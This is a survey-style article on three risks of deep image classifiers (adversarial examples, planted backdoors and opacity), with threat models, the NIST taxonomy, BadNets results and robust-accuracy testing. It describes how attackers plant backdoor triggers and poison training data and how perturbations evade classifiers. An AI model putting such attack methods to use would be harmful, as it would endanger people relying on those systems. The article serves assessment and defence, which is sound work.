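# Adversarial robustness, backdoors and transparency as risks of deep learning models

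## What the three risks are and why they are named together

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic units. The settings of these units come from example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such models recognize road signs for driver assistance systems, help doctors make diagnoses and check people's identities from their faces.

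Deep learning models carry three risks, all of which stem from how developers make them. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a classifier err, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Someone involved in training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The third risk is opacity, which means that people cannot tell from a classifier's internals why it gives a particular output.

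### Training and testing a classifier

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function F that takes an image, written as a long list of pixel values, and returns one probability per class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. What the function does depends on its parameters, a set of numbers usually written Θ. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds further numbers called biases and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ:

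aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The formula is short, but a network repeats it many times. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 16 layers and about 135 million parameters.

Nobody could set so many numbers by hand. Developers instead collect training images, attach the correct label to each, and choose a loss function, which returns a larger number the further the model's output lies from the correct label. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small:

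Θ* = argmin Σ L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its correct label and L the loss. Finding the true minimum is too hard for large networks, so developers use methods that get the loss low enough in practice. The formula measures only agreement with the labels on the training images, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, even one a person would consider irrelevant.

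Developers test the trained model on a separate test set held back from training. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unmanipulated test inputs that it labels correctly. The example from here on is an invented traffic-sign classifier that mislabels 200 of 10,000 test images, which gives it a clean accuracy of 98%. If those images are a random sample of the images it will process on the road, its true accuracy there is very probably within 0.3 percentage points of 98%.

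That "if" assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, as Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a whitepaper by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV inspection bodies, Fraunhofer institutes and others. They expect this assumption to fail sooner or later unless the task is very narrow. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, borrow two precautions from clinical trials. Developers should test on data from another time and another place, and beware of "spectrum bias", where the test set contains too many easy cases.

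The same report describes what can happen when a system meets an input its designers did not plan for. Before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had labelled the person as a vehicle, as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and nobody had attacked the system. Wider testing helps in such cases, but it still samples only situations that arise on their own, and an attacker can construct situations that would not otherwise occur.

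### Adversarial examples

People had found ways past spam filters well before deep learning. For deep networks the story begins with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example". Until then it had seemed natural to assume that a classifier which recognises an image will also recognise any image almost identical to it. They put the assumption to the test by asking, for an image x and a wrong label l, how small a change r could produce that label:

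minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

The symbol ‖r‖₂ denotes the straight-line length of the change when each pixel counts as one coordinate, and the altered pixels must stay within their legal range. An exact solution is impractical to compute for most networks, but approximate solutions were enough. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, the researchers found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network misclassified. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet classified all of its altered images printed in the paper as "ostrich".

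Random changes of similar size have very little effect. In two small networks that read handwritten digits, computed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, about half of the answers were still correct. A test set full of grainy and badly lit photographs will therefore almost never contain an adversarial example by chance.

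Images that fool one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues tested the images that fooled one digit classifier on five others, and the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Some of the errors carried over even between networks with no training images in common. A follow-up paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), took such results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. It also pointed out that linear classifiers, which are among the simplest, have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the problem much as the 2013 paper did and finds that it still affects most convolutional networks.

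The digital version of the attack would slightly change a few pixel values in a photograph of a stop sign, so that the example classifier labels it as a speed limit. The attack can also be physical, and Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues list stickers on traffic signs among the well-known cases.

### Backdoors

Stickers on stop signs also appear in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that brought backdoors to attention, which makes the two risks easy to confuse. Training a large network can take weeks of expensive computing, so many users pay a cloud company to do it or download a model that someone else has trained. *BadNets* considers the case where this supplier is dishonest. The user checks the delivered model on private test images and rejects it if the accuracy falls below a target, so the supplier wants a model that passes this check but gives the wrong answer whenever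 the trigger, such as a sticker, appears.

They built such models to classify American traffic signs as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The triggers were pictures at the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger labelled as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
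| Honest model | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Trigger: bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Trigger: flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The overall accuracy barely moves, and for the flower it even rises a little. The speed-limit column is less flattering to the attacker. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each class against an honest model. But a buyer who had an honest model would hardly need the supplier. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

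Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored model from American to Swedish signs, using only clean images for the retraining. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than a counterpart without the backdoor. On images with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the counterpart. The backdoor's effect was much weaker than in the original model.

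If someone had planted a backdoor in the example classifier, probably none of the 10,000 test images would contain the trigger, so the classifier would still score 98%.

To make an adversarial sticker, an attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool an honestly trained network. The supplier of a backdoored network can instead pick any pattern, including an inconspicuous one, and train the network to react to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, and they expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs. They argue that a classifier is meant to recognise particular features and treat the input accordingly. This seems right, because "a yellow square means speed limit" is the same sort of rule in the network's arithmetic as "a red octagon means stop".

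### Opacity

The complaint that nobody can see how neural networks reach their answers is much older than deep learning. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, counted it among the major criticisms of the technique. They proved in response that networks of a certain class are equivalent to systems of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that can hold to a degree. Five years later, van der Zwaag, Spaanenburg and Slump (2002), in *Analysis of neural networks in terms of domain functions*, wrote that neural networks still had a reputation as a mysterious "black box", despite a good deal of research into how they work.

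Examining a network one unit at a time does little to explain how it works. The paper that introduced adversarial examples to deep learning devoted its other half to this problem. Researchers had been interpreting single units by collecting the images that activate each one most. One unit, for example, seemed to respond to digits with a round lower stroke. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units and got groups of images that looked just as meaningful. If a random mixture is as easy to interpret as a single unit, then naming the units one by one does not recover the rule the network follows.

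Opacity is also different from secrecy. Hamon and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency: access to the implementation (the model's operations and parameters), access to its specifications (such as the training data and procedure), and an understanding of why the model gives the outputs it does. A company can reach the first level by publishing every parameter, as developers of most open-source models do, while nobody, including the company, can reach the third.

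*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives an example with traffic signs ("connectionist" is their word for neural networks and related models). Suppose the photographs of yield signs in a data set all carry the text tag "@yieldphoto". A network can then learn to classify the photographs by the tag and ignore the sign. It will do well on test images from the same source and badly on a road, where signs have no tags, and a person reading its parameters would not be able to tell that it relies on the tag. The 2021 whitepaper mentions real classifiers that did this, including one that identified horses by copyright tags and another that identified pneumonia by the word "portable" on X-ray images.

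### Three root causes

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, all at the BSI, asked why neural networks have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. They trace these weaknesses to three properties, the most basic of which is the size of the input space. LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, takes images of 28 × 28 pixels with 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits. That allows 2⁶²⁷² different inputs, a number with 1,889 digits. VGG-16 takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 1,204,224 bits, and the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. Training fixes the model's behaviour on only a tiny part of this space. Elsewhere the model approximates the true boundary between two classes, and adversarial examples lie where its boundary differs from the true one.

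These figures are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because nearly all of those possible images are meaningless static that no camera will ever produce. A program that computes the average brightness of a photograph has exactly as many possible inputs, so it cannot be tested exhaustively either, but a programmer can read its rule and see that it holds for all of them. An input space too large to test is therefore dangerous only when no one can read the program's rule.

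Size also does not explain why the errors are so close to ordinary pictures. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel cite more than one theory. In one, the cause is the very large number of directions in which an image can leave the region of natural images. In another, it is "non-robust features", patterns in the training data that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

The second root cause is the lack of interpretability, which itself follows from the huge number of parameters. Because of it, people can hardly ever detect an attack by inspecting the model and have to wait until it misbehaves. This matters most for backdoors, which cause no misbehaviour until the trigger appears. In the BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues did find groups of units in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found these units by comparing clean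 images with triggered ones, and a buyer of the model does not have the triggered images.

The third cause is dependence on training data. Networks learn correlations and cannot tell spurious ones from causal ones. Good data and computing power are also expensive, so developers take data sets and half-finished models from outsiders they may have no reason to trust. A backdoor is a false correlation that somebody planted on purpose, while the "@yieldphoto" tag is one that got in by accident. In both cases, as Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues put it, the models "only do what they are supposed to, namely learning correlations". If the theory of non-robust features is correct, dependence on data contributes to adversarial examples too, and attributing adversarial examples to size and backdoors to data is only roughly right.

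### How surveys and official reports group the risks

The literature often does not treat the three risks as a set, even though their causes overlap considerably. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) covers 202 papers under the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". Certification happens before a product goes into use, and explanation happens whenever it later behaves unexpectedly. The survey has long chapters on adversarial examples and interpretability, but no chapter on backdoors and only one short subsection on defence against poisoned data. This is probably because the formula comes from the car and aviation industries, where an authority examines a finished product and does not treat the manufacturer as a suspect. BadNets was also only a year old at the time, which may have contributed.

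Hamon and colleagues chose transparency, reliability and the protection of data as their headings. Adversarial examples fall under reliability, and backdoors appear there only as one possible aim of data poisoning. The third heading reflects the report's purpose of advising European policy makers, for whom data protection law was the obvious starting point. Hamon and colleagues explicitly connect transparency and reliability, warning that opaqueness exposes systems to "strong defects, both intentional and non-intentional".

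The German papers cover different sets of risks. The 2021 whitepaper is about auditing, and it gives a section to each of the three risks because attacks during operation, tampering during training and the difficulty of looking inside a system all make it harder for an auditor to decide whether the system is fit for use. It sets aside attacks that steal data or put a system out of service, to concentrate on whether outputs can be trusted. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of attacks on neural networks, lists evasion attacks (which use adversarial examples), poisoning and backdoor attacks, and privacy attacks. It does not list opacity, because opacity is not an attack.

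That omission points to a difference between the risks. An attacker can create adversarial examples and backdoors, but similar failures also happen without one. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues regard errors under random noise and errors under attack as signs of the same lack of robustness, and an accidental correlation can act much like a planted trigger. Opacity is a condition of the model. Whether or not it wrongs the people a decision affects, it does not make the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but it hides the reason when the model does. If the example classifier mislabels a stop sign, the cause could be a sticker computed to fool it, a planted trigger or an irrelevant detail in the training photographs. The output is the same in each case, and an engineer could not tell which it was by inspecting the model's 135 million parameters.

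## Deciding who might attack the classifier and what counts as failure

An assessor has to start by identifying who could cause the model to err, usually with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of any defence, because without it no experiment could properly refute the claim that the defence works. Nobody can test whether a classifier is "secure" in general, but a tester can refute the claim that someone with stickers, and no access to the camera or the training data, is unable to make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

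### The four dimensions of the NIST taxonomy

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They describe each attack on a classifier by the stage of learning at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack happens during either training or deployment. The attacker may want to make the model useless to everyone (an availability attack), make it give outputs that suit them (an integrity attack), or extract information about the model or its training data (a privacy attack). Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier's labels will care mostly about integrity attacks.

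Capabilities are what the attacker can alter or use: some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs after deployment, or just the ability to send queries and see the answers. The taxonomy also includes attackers who can tamper with training images but not their labels, for instance because the victim does the labelling.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, architecture and training settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can at most query the model. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In the 2023 preprint, Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which grey-box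 attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for white-box attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, are sceptical about how many companies need hardened models.

According to the taxonomy, backdoor poisoning is the only attack that requires control of both training data and test data, which here means the inputs the model receives in use, not the assessor's 10,000 held-back images. The attacker needs both because the trigger must appear first in some training images that carry the label the attacker wants and later in front of the camera. An evasion attack requires only access to the inputs because it exploits errors the model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training.

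There are exceptions on the training side. An attacker who controls the source code or the parameters can plant the association without touching the victim's data, as the dishonest supplier in the BadNets experiments could. The trigger still has to appear in front of the camera, but that gives a traffic-sign classifier little protection, because anyone can put one on a sign.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry which parts of their systems outsiders could access. Only 4.7% reported outside access to both the training data and the inputs. That figure understates outsiders' influence on training, because 48.1% said they take a model from a third party and train it further on their own data. In those cases an outsider has done part of the training without needing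 access to the company's files.

### Three actors and the example classifier

System owners using *FRAME*, a method for ranking such risks (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), fill in a separate questionnaire for each kind of attacker, because an employee, a customer and a stranger differ in what they can do. The table likewise lists each kind of attacker separately for the invented traffic-sign classifier.

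| | Passer-by with a sticker | Supplier of training images | Vendor of pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment | Training; deployment to use a trigger | Training; deployment to use a trigger |
| Goal | Make the car misread a particular sign | Plant a backdoor, or lower accuracy in general | Plant a backdoor |
| Can change | The surface of a sign | Some images, perhaps their labels | Every parameter before delivery |
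| Knows | Little, unless someone extracts the model from a car | Its own images, but probably not the model | The delivered weights, but not the buyer's later training |
| Risk | Adversarial example | Data poisoning | Backdoor in the weights |
| Evidence that would answer it | Robust accuracy and physical road tests | Records of where images and labels came from, and backdoor scans | Supply-chain checks and backdoor scans |

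The clean accuracy of 98% is evidence against only one of these threats. If the image supplier tried to ruin the classifier altogether, the ordinary test would probably reveal it, because such attacks greatly reduce accuracy. The test would not reveal a backdoor from either supplier. If the manufacturer labels the images itself, the image supplier typically has to poison more of them, because its attack can't change the labels. The weights vendor doesn't need to poison the manufacturer's images at all, so inspecting every one of them would not reveal its backdoor.

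Few people who put stickers on signs know anything about neural networks, but they can copy an attack from someone who does. If the classifier is in cars on sale, an expert can buy one, study the model and publish a pattern that works. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers did something similar with an antivirus product from the company Cylance. The researchers took apart the version that home users install and found text that made malicious files pass as harmless. Raff and colleagues count this among the few cases where a hardened model was one of the only workable remedies. The example classifier should therefore face white-box tests, even though its most likely attacker is a passer-by.

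The assessor also has to decide which errors count as failures. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who want any wrong label from those who want a specific one, and point out that a maker of malware detectors may care only about malicious files that pass as benign. A self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit can drive into cross traffic, while one that reads a 50 sign as a 40 mostly just slows the traffic behind it. A test that counts both errors equally could give a classifier that makes a few dangerous errors a better score than one that makes more minor ones.

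Vassilev and colleagues let each organisation decide how much risk it can accept, and ranking the possible attackers cannot be done by calculation alone. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort in a backdoor attack on a German street sign classifier. They recorded 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing and a figure for hardware use, but found no sound way to combine these into one number.

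### Do attackers need unnoticeable changes?

Most research on adversarial examples has assumed a rather unusual attacker, who is given a random photograph, may alter it only within a perturbation budget ε (the largest change the test allows), and succeeds if the label changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, but found no compelling example.

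Real attackers usually have more freedom. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers want the stream to get through. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and someone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs in any case.

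They also tested whether resistance to small changes carries over to larger ones. They took a digit classifier that nobody had broken with changes of the size it was designed to resist, and altered only the background. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

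Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. They call the small-change model "highly limited" and admit in a footnote that few people stand to gain financially from harming self-driving cars. But they argue that its exact rules let researchers measure progress, and that a classifier which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also argue that searching for worst-case failures is useful even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) likewise mentions studying a self-driving car in worst-case situations even if nobody would try to make it crash.

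The two camps disagree less than they seem to, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors originally intended small changes as a toy problem and hoped its solution would generalise. So far, the best solutions mostly haven't. The small-change test is therefore useful for rejecting a classifier but much less useful for approving one. Even from a failure, an assessor can learn less about the threat from a passer-by than Carlini and colleagues suggest, because a passer-by with a sticker can make a large change to a sign but cannot set individual pixels in the camera.

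Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the more practical objection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The standard attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Apruzzese and colleagues say that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This seems right, so evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is not quite evidence that they don't use adversarial examples.

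What the disagreement comes down to for a company is how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to a hardened one. If all errors cost the same, the switch pays off only when

z < A × p

For the example classifier, with A = 98% and one attack in every hundred inputs, the hardened version may lose up to 0.98 percentage points of accuracy. With one attack in 10,000, it may lose only about 0.01 points. This calculation favours hardening, because it assumes that the hardened classifier errs no more often under attack than otherwise. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is a poor assumption when the attacker can choose the junction. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the permissible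 loss at one attack in 10,000 rises to about 0.97 points. An assessor who cannot estimate p to within a factor of a hundred, which must be common, cannot use this calculation to decide whether hardening is worthwhile.

### Real incidents and demonstrations

Criminals attack deployed classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed it deepfakes, photographs or videos of other people. In 2022 federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

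The most detailed evidence on what attackers do comes from a company's phishing detector, a deep learning system that looks for web pages imitating a bank or another trusted site. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe some 9,000 pages from July 2022 about which the detector was uncertain. (Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600.) Most were unlike anything in the training data. About 100 were adversarial examples, made with old tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

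Poisoning has also happened in practice. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On the malware-checking service VirusTotal, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. Tay was not a classifier, but all three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. The example classifier would be exposed to such poisoning only if its maker retrained it on pictures from customers' cars.

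None of these incidents involved a road sign or a planted trigger. Researchers made the stop sign stickers and the spectacle frames that fool face recognition, although Vassilev and colleagues' introduction mentions both as "well-known cases", which a hurried reader could mistake for real incidents. Some attacks on commercial products were also demonstrations, not crimes. Researchers got past Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, and the 2025 malware study attacked a detector in production use.

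The dated incidents in the NIST taxonomy run from 2016 to 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search for incidents.

The record is good evidence that crude attacks are common, but only modest evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in the public AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples, and they answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their phishing sample consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a well-computed adversarial example would be misclassified with high confidence and so never reach the analysts.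 Dormant backdoors are even harder to count.

### Mistakes that spoil a threat model

The worst mistake is to assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying such an attacker, and appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay safe even when everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it, but the design of the defence meets neither condition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of nine defences from a single conference, using attacks fitted to how those defences worked. Companies also leak information, as when a face recognition firm described by Raff and colleagues exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service.

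Apruzzese and colleagues see some value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, since most attackers are poorly informed. That is reasonable for a spam filter, where making attacks harder is a success. It is a bad basis for certifying a car, because one well-informed person can design a sticker that fools the car's classifier and share it with everyone else.

Another mistake is to describe the model and ignore the system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, all of which a spammer has to get through. A sign classifier is also harder to exploit if the car checks its output against a map. Measuring an attacker's effort only by the number of queries is misleading too. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed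 team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation, and a real attacker in a hurry might well have preferred the third-placed team's approach.

Finally, assessors who focus on clever attacks can forget the errors the classifier makes anyway. An attacker can exploit these by submitting unaltered images until one is misclassified, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". With an error rate of 2%, the example classifier would mislabel one photograph in 50 on average. A defence that raised the error rate to 4% would halve the average number of photographs the attacker had to submit.

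## Testing a classifier against adversarial examples

After deciding what kind of attacker to consider, the assessor needs to find out how often that attacker would succeed. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. In most tests now, the tester sets the largest permitted change in advance and checks whether any change within that limit produces a wrong label.

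### What the test measures

For an image x with correct label y, the tester looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the test keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The attack succeeds when y is no longer the most probable class. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

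Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful change exists. For N test images, that is

robust accuracy = (number of images labelled y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / N

The permitted changes include leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the classifier already mislabels counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can never exceed clean accuracy.

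The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L₂ norm is the straight-line length of the change, which Szegedy and colleagues used. Some tests instead use L₀, the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each original value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

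Budgets in different norms are hard to compare without a calculation. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If all of them move by 8 steps, the L₂ length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual L₂ budget for the same images is 0.5. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls this the weaker threat. An attacker could spread that budget evenly and move each value by little more than 2 steps, or use all of it to move a single value by half the range.

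A classifier's robustness in one norm is poor evidence of its robustness in another. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, lists the network XCiT-S12 as labeling 56.14% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under L∞ attack at 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests the same network against an attacker who may change only 20 of the 1,024 pixels, but by any amount, and the network's accuracy falls as low as 7.4%. A sticker is more like the 20-pixel attack than the L∞ attack, so an assessor worried about stickers should not rely on an L∞ score.

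Suppose a tester attacks the traffic-sign classifier on all 10,000 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifier labels 9,800 images correctly without the attack and 6,100 under it, so its measured robust accuracy is 61%. Of the 3,900 images it mislabels under attack, it also mislabels 200 without the attack. The attack caused the other 3,700 errors, so it succeeded on about 38% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

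Its worst-case accuracy on these images is at most 61%. For each of the 3,700 images, the tester has an altered version that the classifier mislabels. For the 6,100 images that withstood the attacks, the tester knows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Trying every permitted change is impossible, since even for an image as small as those in CIFAR-10, the number of such changes has about 3,780 digits. Further attacks can only add to the failures, which is why Salvatore and colleagues describe every measured score as an upper bound. The usual sampling error, about one percentage point here, does not include this uncertainty. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which some training methods make possible.

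### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* begins with the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. A change δ to the image x has this effect on the sum:

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by changing each one by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average size m, the sum then shifts by εmn, so for a fixed ε the shift grows with the size of the image. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the shift is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

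Random noise has a much smaller effect because most of its contributions cancel out, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are of similar size, the worst-case shift for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times the typical random one, which fits the earlier finding that networks are robust to random noise but not to computed changes.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear pieces because those are easier to train. If this is the cause of the weakness, an attack that treats the whole network as linear should work. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, such an attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The original digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change of this size. The deep network's average confidence in its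 mistakes was 97.6%. A much less linear type of network, whose units respond only near particular patterns, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

These experiments show that linearity is enough to cause the problem, but not that it is the only cause. According to the same paper, a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input. The argument also depends heavily on n, the number of values in the image.

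Salvatore and colleagues base their explanation on this number. For each class, they examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the set for a class such as "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 dimensions. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every dimension, any photograph of a truck has a "cat" input close to it.

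They first worked this out for a simplified case in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, so the distance shrinks as d approaches D. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. That alone would not explain adversarial examples, because √50 is about 7, four times the longest change the 8/255 budget allows.

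The measurements on real networks are better evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random starting images. Even the most robust networks' sets had about 250 dimensions. Random samples from almost all the sets looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

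The correlation may also come partly from using a 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore selects typical inputs for an ordinary network but exceptional ones for a robust network, which could account for some of the difference in dimension.

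A third explanation concerns the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary data sets contain many non-robust features, the brittle but predictive patterns mentioned earlier, which mean nothing to people. A network trained only for accuracy will learn to use them.

In one experiment, they trained a new network on a data set of pictures whose labels looked wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly so that an existing network labelled it as a cat, then gave it the training label "cat" although it still looked like a dog. The new network, trained only on such pictures, did clearly better than chance on unaltered test photographs. The small changes must therefore have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain.

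*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains why the experiment had two versions. In one, Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture a random new label, so the visible object did not help predict it. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. A network could then have learned that dog shapes mean "cat", but this rule would have made it mislabel every real dog in the test. The network still beat chance, so it must have learned the non-robust features even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

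Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. *Robust Feature Leakage* concerns the random version, where the small changes may also have carried traces of robust features into the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can happen but point out that it cannot explain the fixed version, where the robust features belong to the wrong class. Wallace (2019) raised a more serious problem in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a model on a completely mislabelled data set of unaltered images, and it also generalised to the original test set. Networks can evidently learn a good deal from another model's mistakes, so the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is weaker evidence for non-robust features than it seems.

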